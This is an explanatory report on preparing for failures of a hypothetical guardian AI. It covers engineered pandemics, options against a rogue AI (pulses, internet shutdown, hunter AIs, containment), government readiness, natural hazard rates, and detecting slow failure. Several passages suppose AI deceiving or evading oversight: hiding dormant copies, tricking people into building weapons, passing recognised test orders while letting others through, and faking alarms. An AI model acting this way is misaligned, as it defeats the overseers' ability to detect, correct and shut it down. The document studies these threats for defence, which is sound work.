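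He doesn't expect the engineered bacteria to take over the soil. Viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them, but the engineered bacteria would have less to eat and could not swap genes with ordinary bacteria. He thinks tiny amounts of them might be present nearly everywhere, in dust, insects and diseased trees. He puts the chance that a release would be catastrophic at more than 10 per cent but no more than 80 per cent.

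This breaks the arithmetic of the two masks. Nobody can put a mask on a field, so a worker outdoors gets only the 100-fold protection of their own mask. Home matters even more. Suppose someone spends eight hours outside in a mask and 16 hours at home without one, in air that is 30 times cleaner. Their daily dose, measured in hours of breathing unfiltered outdoor air, is

8/100 + 16/30 ≈ 0.61

That is about 39 times less than the 24 hours of exposure they would otherwise get, and nearly nine-tenths of the remaining dose comes from the home. If the home's air were 1,000 times cleaner, the total reduction would be 250-fold.

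Nobody knows whether 39-fold or 250-fold would be enough. *A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as $10,000* says that outdoor concentrations are also unknown, and proposes designing for the highest levels of ordinary microbes seen today plus a safety margin. Snyder-Beattie sees a "decent chance" that a 100-fold mask would keep people alive. Patel and colleagues are much further from a plan for this scenario than for an ordinary airborne virus, and mainly recommend building and testing prototype safe rooms and answering basic questions about how well suits and shelters work.

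There would not be enough antibiotics to protect most people. Snyder-Beattie estimates that all US production, including antibiotics for farm animals, would cover only about 10 per cent of Americans, who would need to take them every day for life.

Crops might die too. Snyder-Beattie's team asked a researcher to assume that every crop died at the worst point in the year and could never grow again. The United States would have about 18 months of food, most of it now fed to animals. After that, people could eat bacteria grown on natural gas, which companies already sell as fish feed. Feeding all Americans this way would take about 15 per cent of the country's gas, which could last 500 years, along with 6 per cent of its electricity and perhaps $500 billion of new equipment. Many European countries have closer to six months of food, and poorer countries would have less gas. People everywhere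 would have to build these factories while sheltering from the outside air.

Prevention looks much better than any of these measures. Nearly all the scientists who once wanted to make mirror bacteria now agree that nobody should, but they have not settled which steps toward making them to forbid. Some estimate that making them would cost about $500 million, far more than the roughly $3 million a year that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent on chemical and biological weapons. An agreement among scientists would survive the loss of a guardian AI, but better AI tools could steadily lower the cost of breaking it.

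### Several pathogens, and an attacker who keeps going

A combination of pathogens, like the one Vermeer's team considered, would not in itself make a mask or filter ineffective, because either blocks five airborne viruses as effectively as one. Buterin adds that sequencing would reveal even agents that become dangerous only in combination, although someone would still have to recognise the danger.

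Medical countermeasures are much less effective than simple measures against several pathogens at once. If scientists had an 80 per cent chance of finding a treatment in time for each of five unrelated pathogens, they would have only about a 33 per cent chance of finding all five (0.8⁵). Snyder-Beattie hopes that medicine will favour the defender in the long run. Anything that copies itself needs delicate machinery, and he argues that chemists should always be able to find a molecule that jams it. He calls this speculative and doesn't expect the technology within a few years.

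Snyder-Beattie's plan also assumes that somebody stops the attacker. He thinks this is a fairly safe assumption if the attacker is a terrorist group or a hostile state, since the whole world would turn on them. An AI hidden across many servers would be harder to stop, and might trick people into building its next weapon by telling them they were making a cure. He also concedes that the plan might not survive a nuclear war or attacks on infrastructure. Some Covid-19 vaccines needed more than 200 components from many countries, so an attacker who closed a few ports could delay a cure for months.

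### After an outage and against a hostile guardian

The case for simple measures is strong during an outage of the guardian. Any attacker is probably a group of people whom police and armies can find. Masks and filters work without the guardian, and one set of mask filters lasts longer than the 100 days that a vaccine might take. A second set would cover the year that Covid-19 vaccines took. Employers should store the masks at power stations and hospitals, because an outage could stop deliveries from a central warehouse. People would also need their own sequencing laboratories, or they would lose their warning system when the guardian failed.

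The main remaining obstacle is that governments have not bought the equipment. For an ordinary airborne virus, a few billion dollars would give a large country a good chance of keeping its essential services running. But nobody could responsibly promise that existing equipment would be enough against mirror bacteria.

If the AI itself turned hostile, the same equipment would help less, and how much less would depend on what the AI controlled. Snyder-Beattie thinks defences matter most against an escaped AI that is not vastly superhuman and might risk starting a pandemic before stronger rivals appear. Masks already in people's homes could make such an attack fail, and might deter it.

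A superintelligent defender that turned on humans would be a much more dangerous opponent, since it could send masks to the wrong places and release a new pathogen each month. Physical barriers would still force it to use time and machines against the people its pathogens had missed, but it would remain in power even if people survived.

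## What could be done about a hostile AI already loose

Masks and clean air might keep people alive while a hostile AI attacked them, but someone would still have to stop the AI. Cutting the power works if it runs in one building, but not once copies are running on computers all over the world. People could face this problem if a guardian AI turned hostile, or if it stopped working and an AI it had been holding back got loose.

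### Three last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) asks what the United States could do alone and at short notice against a hostile AI. He assumes that the AI has spread worldwide, or soon will, and that the threat is bad enough to justify enormous collateral damage.

The most drastic option is to try to destroy the equipment the AI runs on with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. Nuclear warheads exploding in space would send out a burst of energy that creates damaging voltages in wires and circuits on the ground.

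Nobody knows how well this would work, and Vermeer sees no practical way to find out short of setting off a real pulse. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field inside about tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. The field is also strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres beneath each explosion. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering just a tenth of it would take

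(0.10 × 150,000,000) / 100,000 = 150 explosions

Firing nuclear warheads to disable the AI with an electromagnetic pulse would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, and they might retaliate. The pulse could also wreck power grids. An AI with shielded robots or stored backups might then recover sooner than the people who fired the warheads. If officials knew which computers to target, they could cut the power locally and do far less damage.

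Shutting down the global internet would leave the AI running but could stop its copies from spreading and working together. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- **Disrupting the system that directs traffic between networks.** The United States would need simultaneous control of nearly all the world's largest network operators, many of them foreign.
- **Disabling the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses.** This looks easier, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are American and the others are in allied countries. But stored copies of the directory would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numbers directly.
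- **Disconnecting exchange points and undersea cables.** There are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables, besides satellites and private links. Closing the busiest sites would slow traffic severely without stopping it.

Even a partial shutdown would disrupt banks, emergency services and power stations. People would also have to hunt down the remaining copies of the AI without using the internet.

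Vermeer's last option is to fight the hostile AI with other AI. "Digital vermin" would be self-copying programs that spread through computers and use up the processing power the hostile AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would find the hostile AI and delete it. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, but they are only ideas. Tight human control might cause a hunter to lose to an opponent without such limits, but removing that control could allow the hunter to go rogue too.

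The hunter would have an important advantage because people could give it whole data centres, while the hostile AI would have to scavenge for computing power. But a former guardian might already control those data centres, and it could have some of the same faults as the hunter.

Vermeer suggests using the options in layers, with the hunter first, then an internet shutdown, and the pulse only if everything else fails. But the later measures could interfere with the hunter. A hunter that travels over the internet can't reach its targets once the internet is off, and a pulse might destroy the computers the hunter runs on.

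He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has spread worldwide, and that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, because acting alone at short notice is risky and probably not enough. Since the available responses are so poor, he also concludes that preventing the situation is extremely important.

Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI, so the paper does not show that every response would fail. With enough planning, many countries could take local measures at the same time.

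### Containing an AI and getting rid of it

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containment, which stops an AI from operating freely, from neutralisation, which keeps it from coming back. People can contain an AI by taking away the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity it depends on. If they restore these before neutralising the AI, it can operate freely again.

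An AI that expected this could hide dormant copies of itself. If there were 1,000 copies and searchers had a 99.9 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others, their chance of finding them all would be only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The surest remedy is to leave the networks off until people have replaced the equipment, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do this unless the disaster had come close to ending humanity. He would use hunter AI at this stage rather than for the initial containment, for which he thinks it would be too slow.

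### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Officials would also have to work out that an AI was responsible. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, the simulated cyberattack mentioned earlier, almost every decision depended on this. Smith and colleagues ran the exercise four times, starting in spring 2025, with 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations. In each two-hour session, participants played the senior officials who advise the president on national security.

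In the first turn, participants learned that someone had attacked driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people had died in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was behind them. In the second turn, set a week later, participants learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control, which had spread around the world and begun taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew what they wanted.

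The participants' plans for each suspect were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation. If China was behind the attack, the participants considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks.

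Identifying attackers would be an especially serious problem after a guardian AI failed, because people would probably have relied on the guardian to do it. A hostile guardian could tell Washington that Beijing was to blame and tell Beijing that Washington was. If the guardian had gone offline, investigators would have to identify attackers without its help.

Participants therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have taken over, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

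They also found that the government lacked much of what they wanted to use:

- a way to shut down particular robots and vehicles without shutting down all of them
- experts who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI, since most AI talent is in private companies
- communications that the AI had not compromised
- clean backup systems for finance, food and health care
- a means of counterattack
- a private channel to the Chinese government about rogue AI

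Some participants wanted to ask civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Others feared that people would smash equipment needed to end the crisis.

The script had already let the AI spread worldwide, so the participants' pessimism is weak evidence about how a real crisis would go. Their list of missing capabilities is more useful, because most of them would also help against a human attacker.

### What governments have prepared

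*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, found gaps at earlier stages. Experts do not agree on which AI abilities or warning signs matter most, according to the report. Detection relies on tests and monitoring by the developers, with few independent checks, and there is no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. If an AI gains control of a lot of resources before anyone notices, containment may fail. The report recommends agreed criteria for detecting a loss of control, better tracking of computing resources, protection for whistleblowers and regular drills at AI companies. It also recommends that governments consider requiring companies to report incidents.

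Shamir, van Soest and colleagues report in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that, in RAND's European exercises, international negotiations moved too slowly for the crisis and governments depended on whatever the AI's developer chose to tell them.

Some governments have started planning. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics (*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, 2025). In July 2026, American lawmakers from both parties introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. They cited an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone intending it (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). The bill would also require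 developers to be able to shut their systems down (PYMNTS, *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*, 2026).

California and Congress produced more proposals for emergency powers in November. None had become law by 23 November. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* warns that the proposals don't make clear what evidence would justify a shutdown.

To shut down an escaped AI, officials need a practical way to do it as well as the legal power to order it. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an escaped AI's electricity fast enough. If the company refused to help, officials would probably have to go to court. They would also have to find the right computers and deal with backup power, which kept data centres running in two recent events after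 they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues say current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to do it.

Britain has a similar problem. In September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, found that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis (Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*).

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) describes how AI companies are preparing for a public backlash. These preparations may protect the companies, but they would not help anyone find or disconnect an escaped AI.

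### Near human level and far above it

People would have a much better chance against an AI near human level than against a superintelligence. Colgan and colleagues think officials would most want to cut the power when a moderately dangerous AI was running on computers they could identify. Such an AI would probably still need humans to supply its electricity and repair its machines, and it might make mistakes that gave it away. Thousands of technicians with keys to the buildings could do a lot of damage to it if they had time to organise.

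Several of these measures would be less effective against a more intelligent AI. Vermeer doubts that an internet shutdown would hold, mainly because a very capable AI could find other ways to send its messages. Gruetzemacher distinguishes cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" from those where it is "impossible", and offers a response plan only for the first group. For the second, he recommends working in advance to make control recoverable, drawing on the physical and mathematical barriers that Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose.

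How far the AI has spread also matters. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after a highly capable AI escapes when it still depends on a few computers that people can find. Even a superintelligence might be vulnerable then, if people noticed in time. But a swarm of fairly simple AIs could be very hard to remove once it had spread across cloud servers and household devices. A former guardian would be highly capable and deeply embedded from the start, and these papers offer almost nothing that would work against it.

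### What people would need beforehand

Officials might refuse to order a shutdown that could kill millions of people, particularly if they were not sure that an AI was responsible. Suppose a shutdown would cause C deaths, an unchecked AI would cause D, and the shutdown would have a chance e of stopping it. If officials think there is a probability q that the AI is really loose and hostile, a shutdown saves lives on average when

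q × e × D > C, which means q > C / (e × D)

Suppose the AI would kill all eight billion people, and the shutdown would kill 10 million and have a 10 per cent chance of working. Officials should then act if they think the chance that the danger is real is above 1.25 per cent. If stores of food and medicine cut the deaths from a shutdown to one million, the threshold falls to 0.125 per cent. Gruetzemacher argues that such preparations would make leaders more willing to act, which could deter an AI from attacking.

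The calculation leaves out the possibility that a shutdown would cripple people's own defences more than it hurt the AI. A low threshold also means more false alarms, and a hostile AI might fake an alarm to get people to switch off the systems protecting them.

Each response needs different preparation. To cut power locally, officials need a current list of large data centres, clear legal authority, and crews who can disconnect the backup supply as well as the grid. An internet shutdown requires agreements with foreign governments and network operators, plus radios that work without the internet. A hunter AI requires dedicated computers and people who have tested whether they can control it. Any response also requires clean offline copies of essential software and staff who know how to restart waterworks and hospitals from them. Preparing for an electromagnetic pulse attack looks like a poor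 use of money, since no amount of training would remove the risk of nuclear retaliation.

Gruetzemacher also proposes controls that people would have to build into machines from the start. Power stations would have physical shutdown switches that no software could override. Robots would stop working unless human-controlled equipment regularly renewed their permission with codes that the robots' hardware checks.

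Permission codes might be one of the few useful restraints on a guardian AI, because its robots would stop if people withheld approval. But if a pandemic killed the people who renewed the codes, or a war cut them off, the robots would stop protecting everyone else. Approval centres in several countries would reduce that danger, but if any one centre could keep the robots running, a hostile guardian would have more people to deceive or threaten.

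## What nature would bring during an outage

Eruptions, epidemics and asteroids would arrive at roughly their usual rate during an outage, whereas a hostile AI could choose the worst moment to strike. The outage would only remove the guardian AI's help in predicting, preventing and surviving these natural hazards. The effect of losing this help depends on how dangerous nature is over the length of the outage and on how much people could do for themselves.

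### How 200,000 years of survival limits the risk

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) infers the natural risk of human extinction from how long the species has lasted. Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years, which would be very unlikely if the natural risk were high. The risk can't be calculated by counting past human extinctions, because there are none, and adding up the known hazards would miss any that scientists have yet to discover.

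The calculation assumes that the yearly risk, μ, has stayed the same throughout. The chance of surviving for t years is then

P(survive t years) = e^(−μt)

If the risk had been 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would have been e^(−200), which is practically zero. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues look for the rate at which survival would have been a one-in-a-million fluke:

e^(−200,000μ) = 1/1,000,000, so μ = 13.8/200,000 ≈ 0.000069

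"An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction" uses the 200,000 years that Homo sapiens has survived to estimate how high the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes could be. The risk is almost certainly below about 1 in 14,000 a year, because at that rate our species would have had only a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long. A tighter limit of 2.3/200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year, warrants only modest confidence, because at that rate the chance of survival would have been one in ten.

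Both numbers are upper bounds, and the risk itself could be far smaller. The one-in-ten test measures how badly a higher rate fits the record. It does not show a 90 per cent chance that the risk is below 1 in 87,000, because that chance would also depend on what people had reason to believe beforehand.

A longer record gives a tighter bound. A Moroccan fossil that may belong to the same species is about 315,000 years old, which would lower the second bound to 1 in 137,000. Counting the whole genus *Homo*, about two million years old, lowers it to 1 in 870,000.

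Evidence from other species fits these bounds. The highest fossil estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per species per million years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year. Species of humans and their extinct relatives typically lasted about 970,000 years, after a correction for gaps in the fossil record.

### Whether survivors can trust their own record

People could never discover that their own species had died out. If science takes a long time to develop, every scientist will look back on their species' long survival, however dangerous the world has been. The 200,000 years that humans have survived might therefore show only that they were lucky.

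Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test this objection with four models of how long a species takes to become able to study its own past. In the simplest model, a species gains this ability by chance at a constant rate. Even if that rate is extremely low, the bound of 1 in 14,000 loosens only to about 1 in 12,000, and the bound of 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. In a very dangerous world, the few species that developed science before dying out would be the ones that did it unusually fast. If species typically died out after 1,000 years, those with scientists would typically have about 1,000 years of history to look back on, not 200,000.

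The bounds fail only if an early start to science was almost impossible. If science always took exactly 200,000 years to emerge, we could learn nothing about the risk from a 200,000-year record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago, so human development does not seem to follow a fixed timetable.

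The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the original bounds need no correction. He imagines Jill, a Martian who would have existed even if humans had died out. She sees that humans have lasted 200,000 years and concludes that their risk of extinction is low. Jack, a human, knows the same facts about human history. The only important difference is that he knows he is Jack, and Thomas sees no reason why this should make Jack's estimate differ from Jill's.

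On Thomas's account, the correction goes wrong by taking for granted that humans survived long enough to develop science. That survival is itself evidence of a low risk. Including it gives

P(alive now, with science | μ) = P(science by now | alive now) × e^(−μt)

The first factor on the right does not depend on μ, so it does not affect comparisons between possible risks. The original bounds therefore hold even if science always takes 200,000 years. Thomas expects some philosophers to dispute his view of how people should reason about which observer they are. The dispute matters little when planning for an outage unless science follows a fixed timetable, because otherwise the correction is usually less than a factor of two.

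### Extinction risk during an outage

Over short periods, the risk is roughly the yearly rate multiplied by the number of years. A ten-year outage would carry a natural extinction risk of at most about 0.07 per cent on the near-certain bound, or 0.011 per cent on the more tentative one. For a century, the figures are about 0.7 and 0.11 per cent. If the record of the whole genus is a fair guide, the ten-year risk is about 0.001 per cent or less.

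These numbers are small, though 0.07 per cent of eight billion people is 5.6 million. They exclude the harm people might do to one another. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues recall that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the extinction risk that year was more than four times their near-certain upper bound on the natural risk. Any human dangers that returned during an outage would be much more worrying than anything nature was likely to do.

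### Eruptions and the food supply

People would be far more likely to face a natural disaster that killed many of them but left most alive. In 1815 Mount Tambora in Indonesia erupted, killing an estimated 100,000 people locally. Global temperatures fell by about a degree, and crop failures led to famine, riots and epidemics.

Lara Mani, a risk researcher at the University of Cambridge, puts the chance of another eruption of that size at one in six per century. The figure comes from traces of sulphur in ancient ice, which imply one such eruption every 625 years. *Magnitude, frequency and climate forcing of global volcanism* (Lin, 2022) compares 1.6 eruptions per thousand years in the ice with 0.3 in geological databases, which probably miss many older eruptions. Geologists also usually classify eruptions by the volume of material thrown out, whereas sulphur shows how strongly an eruption affected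 the climate and is therefore a more useful guide to the threat to harvests.

Supereruptions, which are larger still, happen about once every 15,000 years, according to *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report for the US government. Humans have lived through at least four in the past 100,000 years. One in Guatemala about 79,500 years ago released an exceptional amount of sulphur but did not set off a cold period lasting thousands of years, according to *Ice core evidence for the Los Chocoyos supereruption disputes millennial-scale climate impact* (Innes, Hutchison and colleagues). The particles that block sunlight stay in the atmosphere for several years, so people would need to get through a run of bad harvests. Climate models disagree about how cold those years would be.

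Willis and colleagues found no credible way to prevent a supereruption. People can evacuate if scientists forecast an eruption, as tens of thousands did before Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991. A well-monitored volcano may give weeks or months of warning. But only 27 per cent of eruptions since 1950 had a seismometer nearby, and scientists know the locations of only a handful of the 97 largest eruptions of the past 60,000 years.

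For people farther away, stored food would help most. Suppose an eruption cut world harvests by a fifth for three years. The shortfall would be 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 of a year's harvest, or about seven months of food. American supplies, counting animal feed, would easily cover that, while those of many European countries would fall slightly short. Rich countries could probably manage with some rationing. Countries with small stores would be in much more danger, especially if exporters stopped selling.

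### Asteroids

Willis and colleagues estimate that objects about 30 metres wide, which could destroy a city, hit the Earth about every 100 years. Most come down over the sea or thinly populated land. Objects of about 300 metres, which could devastate a country, arrive every 100,000 years, and those of about 3 kilometres, with global effects, every 10 million years.

People have already done much of a guardian's work on the larger asteroids. A kilometre-wide asteroid hits about once every 500,000 years, which is an average chance of 1 in 5,000 per century. But astronomers have worked out the paths of about 95 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids of that size, and none is on course to hit, which lowers the chance for the next hundred years to about 1 in 120,000. People could still use this information during an outage if someone other than the guardian had kept a copy.

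People have also shown that they can move an asteroid. In September 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that circles a larger one. The crash shortened its orbit of just under 12 hours by about half an hour and changed its speed by less than 3 millimetres per second. After ten years, a lone asteroid given the same push would be only about 850 kilometres off its old course, less than a seventh of the Earth's radius. Its motion around the Sun could magnify the shift.

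Stopping an asteroid that threatened Earth might therefore take several heavier spacecraft, launched many years ahead. If the guardian had been running the rocket factories, people would first have to get them working. Small asteroids can arrive without warning, as one did over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013, injuring about 1,500 people. With a few days' warning, people could at least evacuate a city.

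### Solar storms

The Sun sometimes throws out a cloud of charged particles that disturbs the Earth's magnetic field and drives damaging currents through power lines. The strongest well-documented case, the Carrington event of 1859, disrupted telegraphs. Estimates of how often such a storm occurs range from once a century to once every 500 years. A similar storm today might cause trillions of dollars of damage, and recovery might take several years, though researchers disagree widely about both.

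Telescopes can spot a solar eruption within minutes, and the cloud of plasma it throws out usually takes one to three days to reach the Earth. In 1859 it took less than 18 hours. Forecasters cannot tell how severe the storm will be until the cloud passes spacecraft stationed between the Earth and the Sun, usually less than an hour before it hits. Grid operators can use the time to reduce the load on their lines and disconnect vulnerable equipment. A storm in March 1989 blacked out Quebec for about nine hours. The storm of May 2024, the strongest in two decades, caused no major blackouts, but it was much weaker than the one in 1859.

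A solar storm could also cause the outage by cutting power to a guardian's computers. Suppose a Carrington-sized storm comes once every 150 years and has a 10 per cent chance of stopping the guardian, while all other causes together stop it once every 200 years. About 12 per cent of outages would then begin with a severe solar storm, compared with a chance of about 1 in 55,000 that such a storm comes on any given day. People planning for an outage should therefore allow for having to start without electricity.

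### Pandemics and famines

Natural pandemics are probably the hazard on this list most likely to kill tens of millions of people. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) estimates that the yearly chance of a pandemic as intense as the 1918 influenza has varied between 0.27 and 1.75 per cent since 1600. The same team puts the yearly chance of a pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 at 2 per cent, according to Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought*. Marani and colleagues also estimate that the chance of extreme epidemics could rise as much as threefold in the coming decades, as environmental change helps more diseases cross from animals to humans.

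Their most alarming estimate is that a pandemic killing most of the world's population would now occur more than once every 12,000 years on average. That rate would be slightly above the near-certain upper limit on the rate of extinction, though killing most people is very different from killing everyone. The estimate also extrapolates far beyond the historical record, in which the most intense epidemic, the 1918 influenza, killed between 1 and 5 per cent of humanity.

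People have often fought natural diseases successfully without a superintelligence. They eradicated smallpox by 1980 through vaccination and case tracing. During the 1918 pandemic, American Samoa closed its ports and recorded no influenza deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people. The masks and air filters that might slow an engineered pathogen would also help against a natural one. Warning time could range from months to almost none, depending on how widely laboratories were testing for unfamiliar diseases.

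Historical death tolls give another estimate, but many of them mix natural disasters with wars. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, in *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, counts 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1 per cent of the world's population within a decade, an annual rate of about 2 per cent. Two of these are the world wars, and the other nine, six famines and three epidemics, give an annual rate of about 1.7 per cent. Even these were not purely natural, since European invaders brought smallpox to Mexico and bad government made many famines worse. Steinhardt's figure of 0.2 per cent a year for events that kill a tenth of humanity also comes from a curve that includes wars. In his list, only the Black Death and the Plague of Justinian were that deadly.

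Major famines have become much rarer since 1961, probably because of better farming and storage. That progress would last through an outage only if people could still run the farms, ships and warehouses.

### Whether the long record still applies

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say their bounds cover only risks that have stayed constant or fallen. Critics reply that the bounds therefore leave out much of what matters. Volcanoes may erupt as often as they did 100,000 years ago, but the people living near them have changed enormously.

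Technology has made some natural events more dangerous. This is clearest with solar storms, which did practically no harm for almost all of human history because nobody had a power grid. A deadly disease that would once have died out with a single isolated group of people can now reach every continent by air. Natural events can also set off human disasters. Between 1990 and 2018, seven small asteroid strikes prompted some kind of military reaction. In 1967 a solar storm interfered with American missile-warning radars, and officers suspected that the Soviet Union was jamming them before an attack.

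The bounds still allow a partial answer to this criticism. Anyone who claims that natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must also claim that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times as dangerous as the near-certain bound allows. Air travel might conceivably have done that, but they would need to explain how. If modern conditions had made all natural hazards ten times as likely to cause extinction, the bounds for a ten-year outage would rise to about 0.7 and 0.11 per cent.

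The critics also object that survival of the species does not prove that civilisation would survive, and this objection is harder to answer. A permanent collapse of civilisation would also be an existential catastrophe. Early humans could have lived through many disasters that would ruin a society dependent on electricity and imported food. Global industrial civilisation is only about 200 years old, and putting t = 200 into the same formula gives bounds of 1 in 14 and 1 in 87 a year. Over a ten-year outage, the first would allow a 50 per cent chance of collapse and the second an 11 per cent chance.

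The real chance is probably far lower, but researchers cannot infer that from the length of the record. They would have to study each hazard and each weak point, such as the number of spare transformers or the shipping lanes near active volcanoes. Modern societies also have strengths that early humans lacked, including vaccines, long-distance trade and a population spread over almost all the world's land. The critics give reason to be less reassured, but they do not show that the danger is high because they do not calculate an overall risk.

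A guardian could weaken the reassurance further by changing the world it protected. For instance, it might keep the planet cool by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If the spraying stopped, temperatures would rise quickly, and people might have to deal with that and a pandemic at the same time. The guardian might also have kept common infections away for so long that few people had any immunity when the infections returned. Diseases that Europeans brought to the Americas, where people had little immunity to them, may have killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population.

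Lost skills would matter even more. Throughout the 200,000-year record, some people could always find or grow food without machines. If nobody could do this any longer, a disaster that only subsistence farmers could survive might kill everyone, even though earlier humans had survived similar ones. A few thousand people with these skills might be enough for the species to survive, so the extinction bound could still hold for humanity when it no longer held for people in cities. But if the guardian's services had reached every remote village, there might be no such people left.

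### How the length of the outage changes the answer

The chance of at least one disaster during an outage is

1 − e^(−length of outage / average interval)

This gives the following figures, if the hazards keep to their average rates:

| Hazard | One-year outage | Ten-year outage | Hundred-year outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic as intense as 1918 | 0.3–1.8% | 3–16% | 24–83% |
| Solar storm like 1859 | 0.2–1% | 2–10% | 18–63% |
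| Eruption with a Tambora-sized effect on climate | 0.16% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Supereruption | 0.007% | 0.07% | 0.7% |
| Impact by a 300-metre asteroid | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Extinction from any natural cause (near-certain bound) | below 0.007% | below 0.07% | below 0.7% |

During a one-month outage, the chance of any of the first three disasters is between about 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 400, unless a solar storm caused the outage. The stoppage itself would be more dangerous, because hospitals and waterworks would lose whatever the guardian had been running. Over ten years, the chance of at least one of the three disasters rises to between 6 and 25 per cent, which is high enough to justify storing food, masks and spare transformers. Over a century, it is between 47 and 95 per cent, so people should expect to deal with such a disaster themselves.

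A long outage would also change how well people could cope. Satellites that watch the Sun wear out within a decade or two, and people would have to refill food reserves after using them. But they would also have time to train volcanologists, build vaccine factories and launch satellites of their own. If they spent the first ten years doing this, the next ten could be safer, even though volcanoes would erupt just as often.

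## Whether people would notice a slow failure and still have the skills to act

A slow failure of the guardian AI gives people time that a sudden attack or outage would not. They could retrain staff, reopen laboratories and take back one job at a time while the guardian still did the rest. Human capacity should therefore help most here, but only once somebody has noticed the decline. If the damage becomes irreversible after T years, people notice it after N years, and they need another R years to rebuild the skills to take over, the time to spare is

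T − N − R

Suppose T is 15 years. People who notice the failure after nine years and need five to retrain have one year to spare. People who had stayed in practice might notice after four years and need only one to take over, which would leave ten. People who have lost a skill need time to relearn it, and they also take longer to notice that someone else is doing the job badly.

### What noticing requires

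If a guardian screened DNA orders with an outdated list of dangerous sequences, its reports would not show the threats it missed. To notice them, people would need their own laboratory and biologists who could judge a sequence without the guardian's help.

These biologists could test the guardian by sending it 1,000 disguised dangerous orders a year. Suppose it catches 990 in the first year and five fewer each year after that. Chance often produces a difference of five, so if the biologists compared each year only with the last, they would see nothing worth reporting. Five years later the guardian would catch only 965, and a fall of 25 is very unlikely to be luck, so they should compare each score with the first year's. They should also include newly discovered threats in the test, because a guardian with an outdated list would still catch the old ones.

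If the guardian's goals were drifting too, it might recognise the test orders and handle them correctly while letting others through. Inspectors would then need evidence outside the guardian's control, such as DNA sampled at random from finished deliveries.

Even skilled people miss warning signs. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) examines a cyberattack that cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine on 23 December 2015. The attackers probably got in through deceptive emails sent as early as May 2014. Over the next 575 days they left 34 signs that staff had a good chance of spotting. Sixteen of 52 antivirus programs recognised one of the malicious files, yet it still infected a computer. The signs look clearer in the report than they would have at the time because the analysts knew the outcome, which people inspecting a superintelligent defender would not.

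### How the power to act could drain away

Inspectors who find a problem need someone who can act on it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose the ability to act without any AI attacking them or even seeking power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve human interests because people vote and choose what to buy, and because institutions need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. About 60 per cent of American national output goes to pay for labour. Workers can strike, and police officers can refuse an order. If AI did all this work better and more cheaply, institutions could carry on without people's cooperation. People might keep their votes but lose much of the leverage that makes governments respect them. The researchers compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens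 and can more easily ignore them.

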